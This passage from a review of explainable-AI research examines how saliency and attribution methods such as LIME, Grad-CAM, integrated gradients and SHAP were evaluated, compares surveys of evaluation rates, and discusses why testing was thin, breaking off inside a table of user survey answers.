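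Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness separately from interpretability. For 2,510 photographs, they calculated the rank correlation between each map and an occlusion map of the same classifier's score. The correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM, 0.220 for excitation backprop and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, reached 0.261. This is a better test than the boxes because the occlusion map is based on the model's own output. Still, 0.25 is a weak correlation, and occlusion has its own faults, such as missing redundant evidence. The result supports only the claim that Grad-CAM agrees with occlusion somewhat more than three other methods do, though Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that it was more faithful than all existing methods.

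### Axioms

The 2017 papers on integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and SHAP all argued at least partly from mathematical properties. LRP had done so earlier, by requiring each layer to pass on the whole score. A proof covers every network and every input, which no set of test photographs can do. Axioms also exposed a defect of the plain gradient, which is zero for saturated features. The inventors of integrated gradients could think of no empirical test that would distinguish a bad model from a bad attribution, so it was reasonable for them to argue mathematically instead.

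Wang and colleagues explain that some restriction is necessary because a prediction with d input features has d unknown contributions but only one known output. Infinitely many lists of numbers therefore add up to the right total. Axioms reduce the choice, but Wang and colleagues warn that axioms may not be enough for a meaningful explanation. Completeness alone would allow a method that credits the entire change in score to the top left pixel of every photograph. Sensitivity rules out that method, but it does not rule out a badly chosen reference input.

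The paper on integrated gradients also applied the method to photographs, retinal scans, questions, translations and molecules. These examples showed that the method could run on very different networks and that its output often looked sensible, but the argument for its correctness still relied on the axioms.

### Toy data

If a problem is small enough, researchers can know, or at least predict, what a good explanation should contain. The LRP researchers trained a classifier, which was not a neural network, to recognise image tiles that contained a polygon, with or without circles. LRP's map of the test picture was positive near polygons, negative near circles and close to zero elsewhere. This result is encouraging, but a program that only detected polygons and coloured them red would have produced much the same picture.

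They also tested the method numerically on handwritten digits, including 1,011 threes and 983 fours. Inverting the pixels with the highest relevance lowered the correct digit's score much faster than inverting random pixels or those with relevance near zero. This early form of the deletion test showed that LRP's rankings contained information about the network, but they did not compare the rankings numerically with those of any other attribution method. They acknowledged that it was "not clear how to evaluate the quality of a heatmap beyond simple visual assessment".

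Ribeiro and colleagues ran the most direct test of faithfulness among these papers. They used 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and trained logistic regressions and decision trees that could use at most ten words for any one review. Because such models are readable, the researchers knew which words each prediction used. They then used LIME to pick ten words per prediction. On average, these included more than 90% of the words the model had actually used, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. Baehrens and colleagues' method, which approximates the classifier and takes the gradient of the approximation, found far fewer. So did a greedy method that removes one word at a time. It did especially badly on decision trees, because removing a single word often doesn't change their prediction.

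The test checked which words LIME listed, but not the sizes or signs of their coefficients, and it penalized a wrong word only if that word took a right one's place among the ten. LIME's weighted sum also suits logistic regression, which is itself a weighted sum with one further step. The result therefore gives good reason to trust LIME's choice of words for simple text models, but it doesn't show that LIME works as well on an image classifier with millions of weights.

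In a second experiment with the reviews, Ribeiro and colleagues simulated users who saw only the explanation and had to decide whether to trust the prediction. They labelled a random 25% of the words untrustworthy and called a prediction untrustworthy if it changed when those words were removed. LIME did better than three other methods for four kinds of classifier, but two of the three were held to a stricter rule. For LIME and Baehrens and colleagues' method, the user distrusted a prediction if discounting the untrustworthy words changed the surrogate's answer. For the greedy method and a random list of words, the user distrusted it if even one untrustworthy word appeared. A random list of ten words contains at least one about 94% of the time, so that user would distrust nearly everything. Ribeiro and colleagues explained that those two methods don't show how much each word contributes.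 That is a fair reason for the different rule, but the comparison with Baehrens and colleagues' method is still more informative.

In a third simulation, they added ten artificial words that predicted the label in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They then trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracy differed by at most 0.1% but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5%. Over 800 runs, a simulated user who counted the artificial words in the explanations picked the better forest more often with LIME than with the greedy method.

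DeepLIFT's inventors also used toy data. They planted known patterns in artificial DNA sequences and checked whether the attributions picked out the patterns that determined the label. Like Olden and colleagues' simulations, this test depends on the network having learned the rule behind the data. DeepLIFT's inventors also used each method's attributions to choose which pixels to erase to turn one handwritten digit into another. Lundberg and Lee later reused this digit example to compare SHAP with LIME and DeepLIFT.

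### People

Ribeiro and colleagues used human participants to study three of their questions. For the first two, they recruited crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers saw explanations of the classifier that relied partly on irrelevant words such as "Posting" to distinguish messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The researchers had also trained a second classifier after removing many such words by hand.

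| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out messages | Accuracy on 1,638 new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who chose by held-out accuracy would choose the worse classifier. The workers instead compared six-word explanations of six messages and guessed which classifier would do better in the real world. Each condition had 100 workers. Most guessed correctly in every condition, and more did so with LIME than with the greedy method. Explanations unrelated to the classifiers would be very unlikely to produce this result, so it is some evidence that the explanations were faithful as well as useful. But the greedy explanations also worked well, which suggests that the task didn't require much precision.

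In the second study, workers read LIME's explanations of the original classifier and marked words for deletion. The researchers retrained the classifier without those words and showed the new explanations to other workers, for three rounds in all. Workers took an average of 3.6 minutes per round, and the final classifiers were considerably more accurate on the web pages. That accuracy is an independent measure of success, so the gain can't be due to the explanations merely looking sensible. Ribeiro and colleagues did not compare LIME with another explanation method here, or with a plain list of the most frequent words. Workers might also have deleted "Posting" from such a list.

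The third study became the best known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed ten of its predictions to graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were right, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students answered the same questions about the classifier before and after seeing LIME's explanations of these ten predictions.

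| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Three independent evaluators read the students' reasons and decided by majority whether each had identified the snow. The change is large, and because the researchers had built the fault themselves, they knew the right answer. But 12 students had already suspected the snow, and no control group answered the questions twice without seeing explanations, so some students might have noticed the snow just by looking again. The students also never saw a sound classifier, so the study can't show whether explanations help people distinguish good models from bad ones or just make them more suspicious. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged the small sample and said that they had made the classifier bad on purpose.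 Later accounts sometimes omit that the fault was deliberate. Wang and colleagues, for example, write that Ribeiro and colleagues "observed" a model using snow, and cite it as a reason why explanations are urgently needed. The study shows only that LIME can reveal a fault of this kind when researchers have planted it.

Selvaraju and colleagues also used crowd workers. In their first study, 43 workers looked at maps of photographs that each contained two kinds of object, and said which of the two the map showed. They were right 61.2% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.4% with guided backpropagation. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so Guided Grad-CAM was only about 11 points better than guessing, although the paper stresses its 16.8-point lead over guided backpropagation. The study measured whether people could recognise the intended object in the map, which is closer to plausibility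 than to faithfulness.

Their second study asked 54 workers to compare the reliability of two networks, the older AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16, using only photographs that both had classified correctly. The workers answered on a scale from −2 to 2, where 2 meant that VGG-16 was clearly more reliable. They favoured VGG-16 with both kinds of map, by an average of 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. Because the study compared only one pair of networks, it is impossible to tell whether the workers saw better reasons in VGG-16's maps or just tidier pictures.

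The same paper describes a practical use that resembles the word-deletion study. A classifier trained to distinguish doctors from nurses was 82% accurate on new photographs, and Grad-CAM's maps suggested that it relied on faces and hairstyles. The researchers counted the people in the training photographs and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose to 90%. The maps gave them a useful hint, but correcting such a lopsided training set would probably have raised accuracy whatever the maps showed, and the count alone would have revealed the imbalance.

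Lundberg and Lee instead gave crowd workers models simple enough to understand completely and asked them to divide the credit for an outcome. One model was the sickness score with fever and cough, and the other was presented as a story about three men whose earnings depended on the highest score any of them achieved. The workers' answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, took the same approach with 33 American workers, four small decision trees and three cases for each tree, and again found that Shapley values matched people's intuition.

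Unlike people who are asked whether a saliency map looks right, the workers knew exactly how the model worked. But they were still giving an opinion about fair credit. Their agreement with SHAP is a reason to think that Shapley values capture what people mean by "contribution", at least in models with two or three inputs. It doesn't show whether an approximate SHAP value for a large network, with features filled in by one of several rules, is faithful to that network.

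### The evidence by method

| Method | Pictures | Borrowed vision tasks | Axioms | Toy data or planted answers | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient maps, 2013 | Random test photographs | Object boxes, 46.4% error | None | None | None |
| Deconvnet and occlusion, 2013 | Many for the deconvnet, three photographs for occlusion | None | None | None | None |
| Guided backpropagation, 2014 | Side by side with two other methods | None | None | None | None |
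| LRP, 2015 | Photographs and digits, including failures | Declined, with reasons | Conservation of the score | Polygons and circles; inverted pixels in digits | None |
| LIME, 2016 | A few examples | None | None | 4,000 reviews; planted snow | Crowd workers; 27 students |
| Grad-CAM, 2016 | Many, including a fooled classifier | Object boxes, 56.5% error with one guess; pointing game, 70.6% | None | None | 43 and 54 crowd workers |
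| Integrated gradients, 2017 | Examples from several fields | None | The main argument | None | None |
| DeepLIFT, 2017 | Digits | None | Contributions add up to the change in output | Planted DNA patterns; erased pixels in digits | None |
| SHAP, 2017 | Digits | None | Three properties and a uniqueness proof | Erased pixels in digits | Crowd workers on two tiny models |
| SmoothGrad, 2017 | Side by side with other methods | None | None | None | None |

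## How common was it to rely on examples alone?

The few papers that introduced LIME, Grad-CAM and the other well-known methods may not have had typical standards of evidence. Several teams have since counted how often explanations were tested in much larger groups of papers. In the most direct count, about a third of the papers that introduced a method at major conferences between 2014 and 2020 supported it only with examples. In other counts, the share of papers that included tests ranges from under 1% to more than half, mostly because the counts covered different papers and measured different things.

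### One in three at the main conferences

Nauta and colleagues searched the titles of papers at twelve prominent computer science conferences for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". They found 606 papers and kept 361 after removing workshop papers, tutorials and irrelevant work. Of these, 312 introduced a method. They read the main text of each paper, but not the appendices, and recorded how the paper evaluated its explanations. They ignored measurements of the model's accuracy and the method's running time, because neither shows whether an explanation is good.

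Of the 312 papers, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, 58% included a quantitative evaluation and 22% included a user study. Experts in the relevant field, such as doctors for a medical model, took part in 23% of the user studies, or about 5% of all the papers.

The 58% overstates how many papers tested faithfulness. Of these papers, about 180 in all, 73 measured only one property of their explanations. That property was often what Nauta and colleagues call coherence, meaning agreement with what people already know or expect, which is close to plausibility. A paper with only a localisation test could therefore count as quantitative. Across the papers with measurements, the two most common properties were coherence and how fully the explanation accounts for the model's output, as when a researcher measures a surrogate's fidelity. Faithfulness was less common than either.

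The 33% also needs careful interpretation, because it includes papers that offered arguments instead of measurements. Some relied on mathematical proofs, and others claimed that their models were interpretable by design. The title search must have missed relevant papers too. For example, it could not find the paper on integrated gradients, whose title uses the term "axiomatic attribution".

### Expert systems and recommenders

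*A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations* (Nunes and Jannach, 2020) goes further back and covers software that gives advice, including the expert systems of the 1980s, which reasoned from hand-written rules, and recommender systems, which suggest films or products. Nunes and Jannach searched four databases in August 2016, found 1,209 papers and kept 217. Of these, 101 proposed a technique for generating explanations and 89 described a tool with an explanation feature.

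Only 40 of these 190 papers, or 21%, evaluated their explanations in any way. This was a generous count, which included any evaluation that did more than walk through a toy example. Toy examples were excluded even when the paper called them case studies. Three of the 40 papers measured computing speed.

This result is weak evidence about saliency maps, because about two thirds of the systems used hand-built knowledge and only a quarter used machine learning. Nunes and Jannach also left out visualisations meant for data scientists, and papers that turned neural networks into rules without explaining how end users would see those rules. Their 21% is better read as evidence that limited testing was already common in a related field before deep learning.

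Evaluations appeared in 35% of the technique papers but only 6% of the tool papers. Nunes and Jannach point out that some papers were mainly about something else, such as a new recommendation algorithm, and evaluated only that. For example, a paper on a medical expert system might have carefully tested the system's diagnoses but not its explanations.

The lowest figure for quantitative testing comes from an earlier survey by Adadi and Berrada (2018), *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*. They collected 381 papers from 2004 to 2018 by searching databases and preprints for words such as "interpretable" and "black box", then following references and citations. According to Nauta and colleagues, only 5% of these papers, or about 19, evaluated their method and quantified the result. This is hard to compare with Nauta and colleagues' own figure of 58%, because they don't give the criterion used to reach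 the 5%, and such a broad search would have found general discussions as well as new methods.

### Tests with people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found that 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%, had tested explanations with people. They worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research papers, for titles or abstracts that mentioned explainable AI or something similar. A second search narrowed the 18,254 results to 253 papers that also contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". Three people scored each of the 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found the 128 among the remaining 237.

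This procedure cannot establish the claim in the title. Nobody read the other 18,001 papers, and the calculation treats them all as having no human study. The second search looked for "human", "user" or a similar word just before one of a short list of words, which included "experiment", "test", "evaluation" and "interview" but not "study". An abstract that reported "a user study with 100 participants" and used none of the listed phrases would have been excluded before anyone saw it, so the 128 papers are a minimum.

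Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their search may be imprecise, but say that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. That is still well below the 22% that Nauta and colleagues reported. At 22%, about 4,000 of the 18,254 papers would contain a user study. Missed studies probably explain part of the gap, and differences in the kinds of papers counted explain another part. The Scopus search would include a paper that applied SHAP to a hospital's data without proposing a new method, and such a paper has less reason to recruit participants.

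Even the 128 studies that did test explanations on people may offer weak evidence. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some used only two or three experts. Many did little more than ask whether an explanation was explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse one that contained grammatical or logical errors. Of the 237 papers that mentioned human testing, 109 had not done any, and some of these had only compared their results with labels that people had supplied earlier.

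Suh and colleagues also cite two small surveys that used no such filter. One covered 23 papers from a 2017 workshop on explainable AI and found no empirical testing in any of them. The other covered 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and found that 17 had no user testing. These samples are too small to give a reliable rate, but they make it unlikely that bad keywords alone explain the low figures.

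### Why the figures differ so much

The most recent count covers 617 papers from three machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, mostly from 2023 and 2024. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), an ICML paper calling for firmer foundations in explainability research, used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of the 617. Based on the model's answers, 77% proposed a new method as their main contribution, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, and 11% claimed a user study.

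| Survey | Papers in the denominator | How each paper was judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adadi and Berrada | 381 on explainable AI, 2004–2018 | Rule not stated with the figure | 5% evaluated and quantified |
| Nunes and Jannach | 190 techniques and tools for advice-giving systems, 1980s–2016 | By hand, any evaluation beyond a toy example | 21% evaluated |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 new methods at twelve conferences, 2014–2020 | By hand, from the main text | 33% examples only, 58% quantitative, 22% with users |
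| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 mentioning explainable AI, about a decade | Keywords, then 253 by hand | 0.7% with people |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 at three conferences, mostly 2023–2024 | Language model, from the paper's own claims | 56% faithfulness, 11% with users |

Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%. The 25 answers were also spread over 20 different questions, so the check can't show how well the model recognised faithfulness tests in particular. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that even a correct answer records only what a paper claims, and they did not ask the model to judge whether a test was sound.

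They also didn't count how many papers relied on examples alone. Subtracting 56% from 100% doesn't give that number, because a paper with no faithfulness test might contain another measurement or a proof. Only 18% of the papers were mainly about feature attribution or saliency maps, so the results describe interpretability research in general more than the methods of the 2010s.

The coding rule can change the result even when everyone reads the same papers. Four papers at NeurIPS 2021 had "interpretability" in their titles:

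- One measured how strongly each training image influenced a network that generates images. It checked that images counted as influential for themselves, showed similar-looking examples, and tried the method on detecting unusual images, with a slight effect.
- Another proposed a logical language for asking questions about models, and timed the answers on decision trees.
- A third sped up an image classifier by skipping redundant patches, drew saliency maps from the patches that remained, and judged by eye that these were obviously better than the maps from other methods.
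- The last trained networks to have cleaner saliency maps, and measured whether the maps covered the features needed for classification. It compared them with a random baseline but not with similar earlier methods.

An engineer who wanted evidence that a method helps with a practical task, such as finding a fault in a model, would reject all four papers' evaluations of interpretability. Someone looking for papers with pictures alone would probably pick only the third. Nunes and Jannach would count the timings in the logic paper as an evaluation, but Nauta and colleagues would not. Four papers chosen by one word are too few to estimate how common these practices were, but they show that the answer could be anything from none to most, depending on what counts as an evaluation.

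The best available figure for how many papers relied on examples alone is Nauta and colleagues' 33%. They read every paper in the sample, had a category for this practice, and counted only papers that introduced a method. The figure covers selective conferences, and the rate elsewhere may well have been higher.

### What changed over time

Comparisons within one survey are safer than comparisons between surveys because the same rules apply throughout. In the sample of advice-giving systems, the share with any evaluation rose from 0% in the 1980s to 13% in the 1990s, 30% in the 2000s and 36% from 2010 to 2016. The last increase happened because tool papers, which rarely had evaluations, fell from 45% of the sample in the 2000s to 27% after 2010. Over the same period, the share with an evaluation fell slightly among technique papers, from 50% to 46%, and stayed at about 6% among tool papers.

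Nauta and colleagues found that quantitative evaluation became slightly more common between 2016 and 2020, while the share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell. They left 2014 and 2015 out of this comparison because they had only eight papers from those years. More researchers also published papers that applied or evaluated existing methods without introducing a new one. In the newest count, 56% claimed a faithfulness test, which fits this trend, though the earlier survey has no directly comparable figure.

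Testing with people shows no such rise. The share stayed at about 20% from 2016 to 2020. It was 11% in the newest count, but the lower figure may just reflect which conferences each team chose. The survey of twelve conferences had included CVPR, for computer vision, and ACL, for language processing. When Moshkovitz and colleagues applied the same questions to papers from the 2025 editions of these two, they found user studies in 19% and 20%.

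### Newer interpretability research

Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a network do, partly repeated this pattern. Its researchers often measured their results, but Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write in *MIB*, short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, that they often compared new methods with old ones through ad hoc evaluations. This is a judgement by specialists, not a count. Mueller and colleagues also found that papers defined faithfulness differently when assessing circuits, the sets of components meant to account for how a language model does a task. Some papers treated a circuit as faithful if it performed the task well, others if it behaved like the whole model, and some mixed the two ideas. The choice matters when a component makes the model's answers worse, because that component should be left out under the first definition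 and included under the second. Mueller and colleagues therefore defined a separate score for each. They also fixed the tasks, models and altered inputs, and kept some test data private. On this common test, the features found by sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a network's internal activity into meaningful parts, were no better than the network's ordinary neurons, which shows what separate comparisons can miss.

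## Why was testing so thin?

Some of the inventors said they tested little because they did not know how to tell a right explanation from a wrong one. Other likely causes include unclear goals, persuasive pictures, the cost of user studies and the rewards for publishing new methods. The evidence for these is mostly indirect, as counts of papers show only how often researchers tested their explanations, not why.

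### No right answer and no agreed quantity

The lack of ground truth is the best-documented cause. The LRP researchers and Sundararajan and colleagues both admitted, while choosing their own tests, that they knew of no good one. But it can't be the only cause, because Štrumbelj and Kononenko, and later Ribeiro and colleagues, found models simple enough that the correct explanation was known.

Researchers had also not agreed on what an attribution should measure, and users later got conflicting explanations. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Of the 25, 22 said they almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the results disagree. By disagreement they meant that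 the top features differed, came in a different order or had opposite signs. All but one thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different kinds of number.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them use only the k features with the largest attributions. Suppose one explanation of a loan decision lists debts (−), missed payments (−) and income (+), in that order, and another lists debts (+), income (+) and missed payments (−). With k = 3, the measures give:

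| Measure | Share of the top k features that have | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | A place in both lists | 3/3 |
| Sign agreement | A place in both lists and the same sign | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | The same position in both lists | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | The same position and the same sign | 0 |

The other two measures compare the order of any chosen set of features in two explanations. One is the rank correlation, and the other is the share of feature pairs that have the same order in both explanations.

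They then applied LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods to models trained on records of criminal defendants, credit applications, news articles and photographs. Disagreement varied widely. For the news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP scored the same superpixels, and their rank correlation was 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their rank correlation was 0.001.

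Some of these measures are hard to interpret without knowing what score chance would produce. The records of defendants had only seven features, and Krishna and colleagues compared the top five from each method. Any two lists of five from seven share at least three features, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6. Random lists would average 0.71, so a fairly high score on these records does not show that the methods agree.

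On the records of defendants, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This follows from their formulas, because the plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure slopes, while gradient × input and integrated gradients measure contributions. Ranking the same features by slope and by contribution can give opposite orders, both of them correct.

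Sarpong and Commey made a general version of this reply in 2026. They write that it would be strange for two methods to agree when they compute different quantities. They advise a user who finds a disagreement to check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then to compare the reference inputs and replacement rules, and then to measure the sampling error. They count a disagreement as substantive only if it remains after these checks.

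Other recent papers trace disagreement to similar choices. *GRANITE* (2026) describes a model in which one feature has a purely linear effect, yet that feature's attribution still depends on whether the values that replace missing features preserve the correlations in the data. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) notes that even a single method can give conflicting explanations, since changing the size of occlusion's grey square can move the highlights to another part of the picture. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) accepts that the methods measure different things and concludes that nobody should call a model's explanations stable without naming the method.

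The reply is convincing for slopes and contributions, but it helps less if a data scientist ran both methods to learn why the bank refused an applicant and now has two rankings. It also supports the idea that disagreement over what to measure held back testing, because a shared test needs one quantity and the inventors of these methods had defined several.

Krishna and colleagues also studied how people choose between conflicting explanations. They showed 25 participants, about half of them academics, pairs of explanations of a neural network's predictions about defendants. When a disagreement involved KernelSHAP, participants relied on it 66.7% of the time; for gradient × input, the figure was 7.0%. None of the three main reasons they gave involved checking the explanation against the model. A third of the reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date. In another third, participants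 said that one explanation fitted their intuition better, and in 23% they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

The paper also reports that in 86% of responses, people either used arbitrary rules of thumb to resolve such conflicts or did not know how to resolve them. That figure seems to be based on 14 people who had met the problem in their own work. Seven had personal rules for choosing, five had no method, and two suggested a measure such as fidelity. The sample is small and covers users in 2022 rather than the inventors of the methods.

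### The impossibility theorem

Several papers from 2017 argued from axioms instead of tests. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that two of the most popular axioms don't guarantee an answer to questions users often ask.

Their theorem concerns a user who wants to know how a model would respond if one feature changed by up to δ. Using only the attribution, the user must choose between two answers, such as "the score rises with income" and "the score falls with income". Specificity is the probability of choosing the first answer when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of choosing the second when it is true. Both are worst-case probabilities over all models for which the relevant answer is true. The two add up to 1 for any user who guesses without the attribution; for example, a coin flip gives 0.5 for each.

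The theorem has three conditions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Completeness may refer to a single reference or to an average over several. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.
- At least part of the reference lies outside the range of values the user is asking about. A black image usually meets this condition.
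- The class of models is flexible enough to take simple piecewise-linear shapes away from the input. ReLU networks of reasonable size are.

Under these conditions,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

No way of reading the attribution, however clever, has a better guarantee than blind guessing.

Two models with a single feature, income, show why. The applicant's income is 2 and the reference is 0.

- f₁(x) = x/2
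- f₂(x) = x up to 1.5, and 3 − x above that

Both models output 0 at the reference and 1 for the applicant, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 in both cases. But a slightly higher income would raise the first score and lower the second. Linearity extends the same construction to models with many features.

The plain gradient isn't complete, but it answers this question perfectly if the change is small enough. It can be wrong about larger changes. A complete attribution depends on what the model does at the reference, which may be far from the applicant.

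A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether ordinary training produces such models. Bilodeau and colleagues first looked at a simple family of functions, axⁿ − x, with a random value of a. They proved that, for suitable references, a complete and linear attribution has the opposite sign to the slope at least a quarter of the time.

They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. To get the right answers, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tables, but no method did so on the images.

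The result for images is less damaging than it sounds. The tests concerned single pixels, which few users care about, and the SHAP program estimated the pixels' values by masking whole groups of them. The result for tables is more troubling, because an applicant might ask a question such as whether a higher income would help.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend putting such questions to the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters, a user can change it and run the model again. Suppose the output never changes faster than L per unit of the feature. Then n random checks within a distance δ never raise a false alarm, and they detect an effect of size ε with a probability of at least

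1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

Five checks are enough for 92% when L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01. The number of checks needed grows exponentially when several features can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting more than 90% of effects for ten pixels of a watermark would take about 20,000 runs of the model.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for much simpler functions with one group of correlated features. It also proves that scoring features in groups avoids the problem and proposes a model built on this idea.

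Neither result makes attributions useless. Integrated gradients still divides the change from the reference among the features, as it was designed to do. But the theorem shows that completeness and linearity did not remove the need to test a method on the question users had in mind. The excuse about ground truth is also weaker, because Bilodeau and colleagues could calculate right answers for real networks once they had fixed a question.

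### Unclear goals

Many papers never specified what question their explanations were meant to answer. Moshkovitz and colleagues counted recent papers and found that only 11% claimed to formally define an explanation or an interpretable model, although about 20% emphasised theory. They contrast this with counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to an input that would alter the decision. For example, anyone with access to the model can check the claim that an applicant would have got a loan with €2,000 less debt.

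An answer to "Which features mattered?" is much harder to check, because the question could mean several things. Even some of the methods' settings have no stated meaning. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of LIME's neighbourhood, which users must choose without being told what aspect of the explanation it controls.

Different goals also call for different tests. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, of whom 20 wanted explanations to increase trust and 18 wanted them to find faults in models. A plausible but unfaithful map might increase trust, yet it would be harmful to someone looking for faults. A faithful map can fail too, as in Moshkovitz and colleagues' example of a mammogram map that correctly highlights a lesion the radiologist had already found but doesn't help with the diagnosis or the next step.

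Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a way to organise the tests as early as 2017, in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. As Moshkovitz and colleagues summarise it, they distinguished three levels:

- Application-grounded tests have experts do a real task, such as loan officers deciding on real applications.
- Human-grounded tests have ordinary people do a simplified task. The crowd workers who compared two classifiers with LIME's help took part in a test of this kind.
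- Functionally-grounded tests involve no people. A surrogate's fidelity is one example.

Sarpong and Commey report that most tests of attribution methods have been functionally-grounded (using proxy measures, without human subjects) and that application-grounded tests (with people doing real tasks) remain rare. So publishing a scheme for classifying tests did not by itself change what researchers did.

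The shortage of definitions is documented, at least for recent papers. Its effect on testing is inferred, but the inference is strong because nobody can design a test for a claim the author hasn't stated.

### Intuition and pictures

Researchers may also have trusted their own sense of a good explanation. Springenberg and colleagues judged guided backpropagation's maps by eye, and SmoothGrad's inventors judged theirs the same way. It is unclear from the papers whether they thought this was enough or had nothing better.

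The users in the survey relied on similar judgements. Fifteen of the 34 compared explanations with expert knowledge, and five did not check them at all because the explanations matched their expectations. Both groups were judging whether an explanation was plausible, not whether it was faithful to the model. Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to draw less on intuition and more on philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, where people have studied explanation for much longer. They point to work such as Miller's 2019 paper on what the social sciences can teach AI researchers.

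Pictures make intuition more persuasive. A heatmap on a dog's face can convince a reader without statistics, and the author decides which heatmaps to print. If a method produces a convincing map for one photograph in ten, an author who tries 100 photographs can expect ten convincing ones, enough to fill a page. Simonyan and colleagues avoided this selection by drawing their examples at random. Moshkovitz and colleagues say that treating a visualisation as validation is a common pitfall in this field.

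Attractive pictures may have led researchers to test less, but this is conjecture, and there is evidence against them being the main cause. Nunes and Jannach also found little testing in advice-giving systems, many of which predate saliency maps for deep networks.

### The cost of user studies

User studies take time and money. Researchers must recruit participants, design a task and often get approval from an ethics board, as Krishna and colleagues and Moshkovitz and colleagues did. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that this effort and expense deters machine-learning researchers from running user studies, though they call the evidence anecdotal.

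They also report that such studies are more common at conferences on human–computer interaction, where researchers face much the same expenses. This suggests training and custom matter as well as cost. Some studies, such as the word-deletion study with LIME, were also quick. A study with doctors or judges would be far more expensive, so cost explains the lack of experts better than it explains the lack of participants in general.

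Cost explains even less about the shortage of automatic tests. Ribeiro and colleagues checked LIME against readable models without using participants, and other inventors could have run similar checks.

### Rewards for new methods

Researchers can publish a new method with a few favourable comparisons, but they may find it harder to publish work showing that an old method fails, even if it took just as long. Moshkovitz and colleagues ask reviewers to treat a clear problem statement or a well-designed evaluation as a contribution in its own right, which implies they think reviewers often don't.

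A large share of recent papers have a new method as their main contribution, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. Authors may prefer inventing methods, and published papers don't show what reviewers rejected. Separating the two explanations would require comparing accepted and rejected submissions.

Sometimes the explanation method was a small part of a paper about something else. Guided backpropagation, for example, appeared in a paper that reviewers could reasonably have accepted for its classifiers alone. It is fairly clear from the paper that this is why the method was tested so little.

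Authors were also free to choose their own measures. In the recent papers, 74% claimed to compare their work with existing methods, but about 17% also proposed a new measure. The choice of measure can decide which method wins, as when Grad-CAM beat CAM with one guess but not with five. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that scored best on one measure of faithfulness often scored worst on another. This freedom is well documented, but whether authors used it deliberately is unknown. They could have favoured their own methods without meaning to, since a person who tries several measures will naturally find the favourable one more convincing.

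### Users chose what was easy to run

Poorly tested methods could still become popular. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 43 people, 34 of whom had used post-hoc methods in a recent project. Of those 34, about 70% worked in academia and 18% in industry, though respondents could give several answers to each question.

| Question | Answer | Respondents, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you choose this method? | Easy to implement or well documented | 18 |
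| | Popular | 16 |
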